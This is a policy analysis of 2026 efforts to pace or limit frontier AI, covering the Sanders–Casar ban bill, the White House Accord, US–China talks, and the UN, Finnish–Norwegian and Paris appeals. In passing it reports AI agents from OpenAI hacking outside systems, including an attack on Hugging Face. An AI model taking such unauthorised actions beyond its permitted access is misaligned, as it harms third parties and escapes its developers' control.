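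Sanders and Casar lead the members who do want to stop. Their bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and destroy any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced closure. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist. Among the Democrats elected in November, Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and Representative-elect William Lawrence has called for a pause on AI development.

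The bill's sponsors define the system it would ban inconsistently. Their one-page summary describes a system that can match human performance, but the release introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes one that exceeds human performance across most domains. Companies may well build a system that meets only the first definition before they build one that meets the second, so the difference could decide when the permanent ban begins.

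It is also unclear when the pause would end, because that depends on the new department's rules. An opponent of AI could prolong the pause by delaying the rules, and a president who disliked the pause could end it early by appointing officials to write weak ones.

Progressives and company heads disagree about the remedy even when they describe the same danger. When Sanders introduced the bill, he said that a driver racing towards a cliff has to brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Casar repeated his call for a ban in response to Amodei's November essay, according to Common Dreams. A member of Congress who wants some kind of slowdown therefore has to choose between two groups that each consider the other's plan a mistake.

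### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because Trump ordered the federal government that day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, so the Accord concerns the models that companies are building now.

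The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
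2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the insiders and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet to agree on standards and best practices.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump calls it "morally binding". It also does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The Accord does not limit how fast AI may advance or set a capability level at which a company has to stop.

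Thayer writes in Townhall that each developer agreed under the Accord to embed outside evaluators in its laboratories. The Accord's published wording is weaker, since an auditor who visited once a year would satisfy it. OpenAI and Anthropic promised embedded evaluators separately from the Accord. The difference in wording matters because Thayer's 75% rule on compute relies on embedded evaluators.

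The Accord's best feature is that it would give safety warnings a route to the board. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, an independent board committee would receive the safety team's reports, which might make such warnings harder for executives to suppress. But if the committee did nothing, the Accord would give the government no power to step in.

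The people involved disagree about whether the signed text is only a first step. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, and credited the president. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". His reading is consistent with the text, which says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Because the president signed the text, anyone proposing a law on audits can cite that sentence in support.

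### Whether China would agree

Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He objects to international supervision but has been willing to discuss AI directly with President Xi. An agreement with China would be easier for him to accept than a UN agency. This is one practical reason to begin with two parties, as MIRI's draft and Plan A do.

One of the central arguments in Washington against strict limits is that China would carry on developing advanced AI. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in September, adding that the United States was ahead and that he would keep it there. The argument about China is a serious objection to purely American limits, as some of Gan's simulations showed.

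The objection partly applies to the Sanders–Casar bill, since its pause would start before China had agreed to anything. In response, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. In an Associated Press interview published by the Los Angeles Times, Sanders also cited Ronald Reagan, a Republican hero, who "was smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev". But Reagan kept installing missiles in Europe until he had a treaty, so his example supports negotiating a joint pause more than starting one alone.

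As a second reply to those who think nobody would stop, Sanders in March quoted several company heads who had said they would slow down under the right conditions. Amodei, for example, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too, according to Sanders's office. Such statements are evidence that American companies might accept an agreement, but not that China would.

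The government's record on chip exports fits poorly with its talk of winning. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

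Congress may now tighten the rules. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. With fewer chips, China would need longer to catch up, so the United States could slow down at less risk. But unless Congress repealed the ban, American negotiators working on a future agreement could no longer offer to sell China those chips in return for accepting inspections.

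### Lost cures and the power of large companies

Thayer cites medicine as well as China in arguing against a halt. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, and he wants AI companies to work on that instead of on systems that build their own successors. He also challenges those who promise cures, saying Americans are entitled to ask which diseases AI has cured since Amodei published an optimistic essay about its benefits in 2024.

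A conservative can accept this version of the case for slowing down, because it would require companies to use their chips differently without requiring the country to have less AI. Sanders and Casar have done less to answer the objection about lost cures. Their one-page summary mentions no exception for medical research, although many supporters of a ban would gladly allow one.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even if the estimate is right, it measures the cost of differing state laws, so it is a poor guide to the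 cost of an international limit on frontier training, under which businesses could keep adopting existing models.

Both left and right suspect that the largest companies would benefit from rules they helped write. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss regulating frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the resulting rules stayed private. Sanders says that a "handful of Big Tech CEOs" should not write their own rules. The companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on safety, a request Thayer calls "dubious".

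Each camp has an answer to suspicion of the companies. Amodei and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would exempt small companies. Sanders presents his ban as a restraint on "AI oligarchs", and it would hurt the leading companies most, because they are closest to building what it forbids. Suspicion of the companies is therefore a better argument against pacing by voluntary agreement than against a ban or a public regulator.

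### What voters say

Thayer cites two polls without naming the pollsters. In one, from September, a majority, including most Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to developing superintelligence. In the other, 63% believed the technology could destroy humanity. Thayer has no obvious reason to exaggerate these results, since he opposes a complete halt, but they are weak evidence without the exact questions and sample sizes. The second result also doesn't show how likely respondents thought destruction was, because someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both say it could happen.

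Small changes in the wording of a poll question can change the result a great deal. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% opposed building superintelligence for now, but only 30% thought nobody should ever build it. Trump's change of vocabulary makes the problem worse, because if "super intelligence" comes to mean all AI, a voter who hears of a plan to ban superintelligence may think the ban would cover ChatGPT.

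AI influenced the midterm elections in November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But because the question combined AI with data centres, the result doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of losing control of AI. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Other polling suggests that local and environmental worries explain part of these results. In a survey by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

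Opposition to data centres has united politicians who agree on little else. They include Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Restrictions on data centres could slow AI whatever the reason for them, since compute is one of the main things that AI companies need. But companies can move to places with fewer restrictions, and voters who object only because of their electricity bills may be satisfied once the companies pay for their own power. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections of this kind for electricity customers.

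### Where the bills stand

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bills below bear most directly on slowing or controlling advanced AI.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium (Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez) | Stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards | In the Senate Commerce Committee since 25 March |
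| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require audits and incident reports, and allow emergency stops | Introduced in the House on 23 July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely | Introduced in the House in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced in both chambers on 23 September |
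| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China | Members want parts of it in the defence bill |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Planned |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Require companies to be able to shut down their AI, and let the government order it | Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |

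None of these bills has become law. Any that Congress has not passed will expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What Democratic control could change

Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Their majority lets them choose which bills reach a vote, but it isn't large enough to overcome the opposition of a united Republican Party or the president:

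| Aim | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate on most bills in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

A bill on audits or incident reports might win the votes of four Republican senators, since Republicans have already sponsored similar measures. The Sanders–Casar bill would need those votes too, and it doesn't yet have the support of the whole Democratic Party. Even if it passed, Trump would almost certainly veto it. Congress can urge a president to negotiate a treaty but can't negotiate one itself.

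The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. Trahan's plan of 19 November, released after the election, would let states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, bringing the House bill closer to what Amodei wants and making it more useful to advocates of pacing. Trahan has not released the full text, and she may lose the support of Obernolte, her Republican partner, who has not yet agreed to the changes.

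Investigations are the most certain change, because Democrats can begin them without Trump's signature. They plan to examine the companies' disclosure of safety incidents and the administration's decisions on chip exports, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested there will be many subpoenas. The companies' records could show whether their safety work is falling behind, which the argument assumes but outsiders have had trouble testing.

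Democrats have not agreed on who should do this work. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI and then lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

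States may act sooner, because Democrats will hold 30 governorships and Congress has been reluctant to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A state can make companies report accidents or submit to audits, and California and New York have already passed safety laws. But no state can make an agreement with China, so advocates still have to persuade a president to pursue that part of the plan.

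## How China, the United Nations and other governments have received it

President Trump has been willing to discuss AI with China, but so far not to slow its development. In 2026 the two governments agreed in writing to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, and their leaders talked about going further. Meanwhile, a group of mostly smaller countries asked for common safety tests and an international body to oversee frontier AI, but none of these commitments limits training runs.

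### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely, except that the Chinese version refers to AI instead of "Super Intelligence". The White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use "Super Intelligence", Trump's term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The difference is harmless in a promise to talk, but a treaty would need one definition that both sides accept.

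InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require such reports nationally, but Congress has not passed it.

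Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice of threshold matters because the Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's but probably not Chan's.

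A government also can't share information it doesn't have. OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, so if the victim had been a Chinese company, the US government would have had nothing to tell China during that week.

The channel could still stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which is especially valuable if each is prepared to sabotage the other's projects. It would do little to expose cheating, because each government would decide what to report.

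### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

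Bessent described the agreement's scope in two different ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which could include a drone's decision to change course. He also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would allow AI to take smaller ones autonomously.

Even the stricter version might change little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the AI's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second is involved in the decision but hardly controls it, and a foreign inspector would struggle to distinguish this from real control.

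In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had already made a narrower agreement, affirming that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. The Shenzhen understanding covers more decisions but is known only from an official's account of a private meeting. It also concerns how armies use AI, so it would not slow the development of stronger models even if both countries kept to it.

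On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would require or when anyone would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Before the September summit he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". This change in his language over two months has some value, but it includes no commitment that negotiators could enforce.

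### What China says it wants

China set out its general position in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or political system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and using technological monopolies or unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains. American limits on chip exports are an obvious target. It also supports risk-based testing and discussion of an international institution within the United Nations. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

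The 2023 initiative already stated that AI should always remain under human control. Xi used almost the same words in Shenzhen, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He was repeating an established position, so his statement is weak evidence of a new willingness to accept limits.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries in September to "attach equal importance to development and security", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China wants international rules for AI and Trump rejects them, so Trump had overstated the similarity when he claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI alone. But Fu didn't ask anyone to develop AI more slowly, and the 2023 initiative doesn't include such a request either.

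Whether a slowdown would suit China depends on the agreement's design. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind. If both countries stopped training at once, the follower would stay six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. If they instead agreed on a ceiling at the leader's present level, the follower could keep training until it reached the ceiling, which would take 12 months. A government that is behind should therefore prefer a ceiling to a freeze, while the leader should prefer a freeze, as long as it trusts itself to use its lead safely.

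Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, VOA reports. A government with that belief may not welcome the enforced tie that Plan A offers, because signing would mean giving up a chance to win. Inspections could also show the United States how far behind China was, which gives China a reason to refuse them even if it has no secret project to hide.

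### How export controls get in the way

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new rules restricting Chinese access to advanced chips. They cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can use remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few while trying to build their own.

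These controls could give the United States more room to slow down, but they also make an agreement harder to reach. A government that has just lost access to chips has reason to suspect that a proposed limit on training is another attempt to hold it back.

The controls may also make an agreement harder to check. Inspectors can trace a chip made in Taiwan through the manufacturer's sales records. They would have more trouble counting chips from Chinese factories they could not enter. Trump acknowledged part of the problem when he said of China, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

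Bessent defends the American lead partly on safety grounds. He calls Chinese models "dangerous" and considers stronger American models the best defence against them. But OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which relied on a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted. This suggests that an American lead would not protect other countries from American accidents, though it doesn't show that Chinese models are safe.

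### The leaders' appeal at the United Nations

World leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly in the week of 21 September. That Monday, the UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal the same day, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

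The 22 names at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, though press reports often mention 22 countries. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should accept mandatory tests before they deploy a frontier model, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
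2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The third request comes closer to a verified limit than anything Washington and Beijing have announced, because it includes both thresholds and verification. But crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, with no requirement to stop. The appeal is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Its organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

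Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compares the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Governments founded that agency in 1957, 11 years before opening the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. This shows that governments can create an institution before agreeing on the limits it will monitor, though advocates of a slowdown doubt there is that much time. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers a body like the nuclear agency, but has left its form open because some governments are wary of the UN.

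UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal and used his farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI. He came closer than the signatories to asking for a slowdown, but he can't commit any government to one.

### Safety and access at the Security Council

On 23 September France convened a Security Council meeting on AI, where the speakers included Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The governments disagreed about who should oversee the technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the French foreign minister called for an international framework. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. Michael Kratsios, an adviser to Trump, wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practices, without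 a global regulator. The United States can veto any Council resolution that would create binding rules.

Amodei asked the Security Council for less than he wants from Congress. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he suggested "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common standards for testing models. Such a ban is much easier to accept than a limit on training because no company would have to give up a more capable model, but it would do less to prevent loss of control.

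Delangue told the Council that the "biggest risk" was unequal access to powerful AI, which could leave most companies and countries at a disadvantage to the few that have it. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal includes a similar concern, since its signatories want more oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

So far governments can ask for both safety and access without much conflict. Testing a model may delay its release, but it doesn't normally deprive Kenya of that model, and help with evaluations gives Kenya something it lacks. A cap on training would deprive countries of future models, and those without frontier companies would probably want a share of the benefits in return. Open models already bring safety and access into conflict. Delangue recommends them as a remedy for unequal access because anyone can download and keep them, but this also means that governments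 couldn't recall one that turned out to be dangerous, even under a treaty.

### Europe and the Paris Call

Some critics think governments don't need to wait for a global agreement. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants each country to bar AI companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, says a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

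The European Union has the most relevant law. Its AI Act requires companies whose models pose a systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, but it does not cap the size of a training run. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. Those duties concern how people use AI, so postponing them would have little direct effect on frontier training, but the proposal suggests that Europe will hesitate to impose costs on its industry for the sake of safety.

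The British government has been readier to offer expertise on AI than to propose limits on it. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants other countries to draw on Britain's AI Security Institute, and plans to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. He also stresses that AI could help treat cancer and dementia, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

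Burnham joined a video meeting on 9 November at which President Macron announced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Signatories support independent evaluations, shared warnings about serious incidents and ways to shut models down, and would publish results that contained no sensitive information. The text presents these measures as a foundation for "safe adoption" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), so its purpose is to make AI use safer, not to slow AI's advance.

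France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. The leaders of Britain and Japan attended, as did Bessent, but Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists none of their countries among the signatories. Macron's office gave no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, says the Call lacks enforcement power. That criticism is fair, but if a company that signed later refuses an independent evaluation, governments can point to its promise.

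### How far these steps are from a verified limit

| Commitment | Legal force | Verification | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Written political promise | None | Talks on risks and benefits |
| US–China incident channel | Written political promise | None | Incidents that neither side has publicly defined |
| Human control of military decisions | None; known from Bessent's remarks | None | Military use of AI |
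| US–China "joint guardrails" | None; known from Trump's remarks | None | Not stated |
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal | Not binding | Suggests an institution that could enable it | Testing, incident reports and a possible institution |
| Paris Call | No stated penalties | Independent evaluations | Testing, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the European Union | Regulators can demand information and evaluate models | Safety duties, but no cap on training |

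The AI Act shows that governments can impose legal duties on frontier companies, but it doesn't commit the United States and China to mutual restraint. The US–China promises involve the right two countries but don't restrict either of them. The two governments could make the incident channel a first step towards a limit by using it to exchange lists of their largest data centres, which each could compare with satellite images. That would test whether they can check each other's statements before they have to agree on how strict the limit should be.

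According to a column in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, Amodei wants an agreement with China that sets a "speed limit" on AI's self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the American–Soviet arms talks that began in 1969. The columnist would settle for the United States, China and the European Union making sure by the early 2030s that someone can stop any frontier system, without requiring those in the lead to slow down. If Christiano is even roughly right about how soon superintelligence could arrive, that deadline is too late.

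The column cites 1963 as an encouraging precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August. But they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, five years before the hotline agreement. The United States and China have promised an AI hotline but have not announced any negotiations on a training limit.
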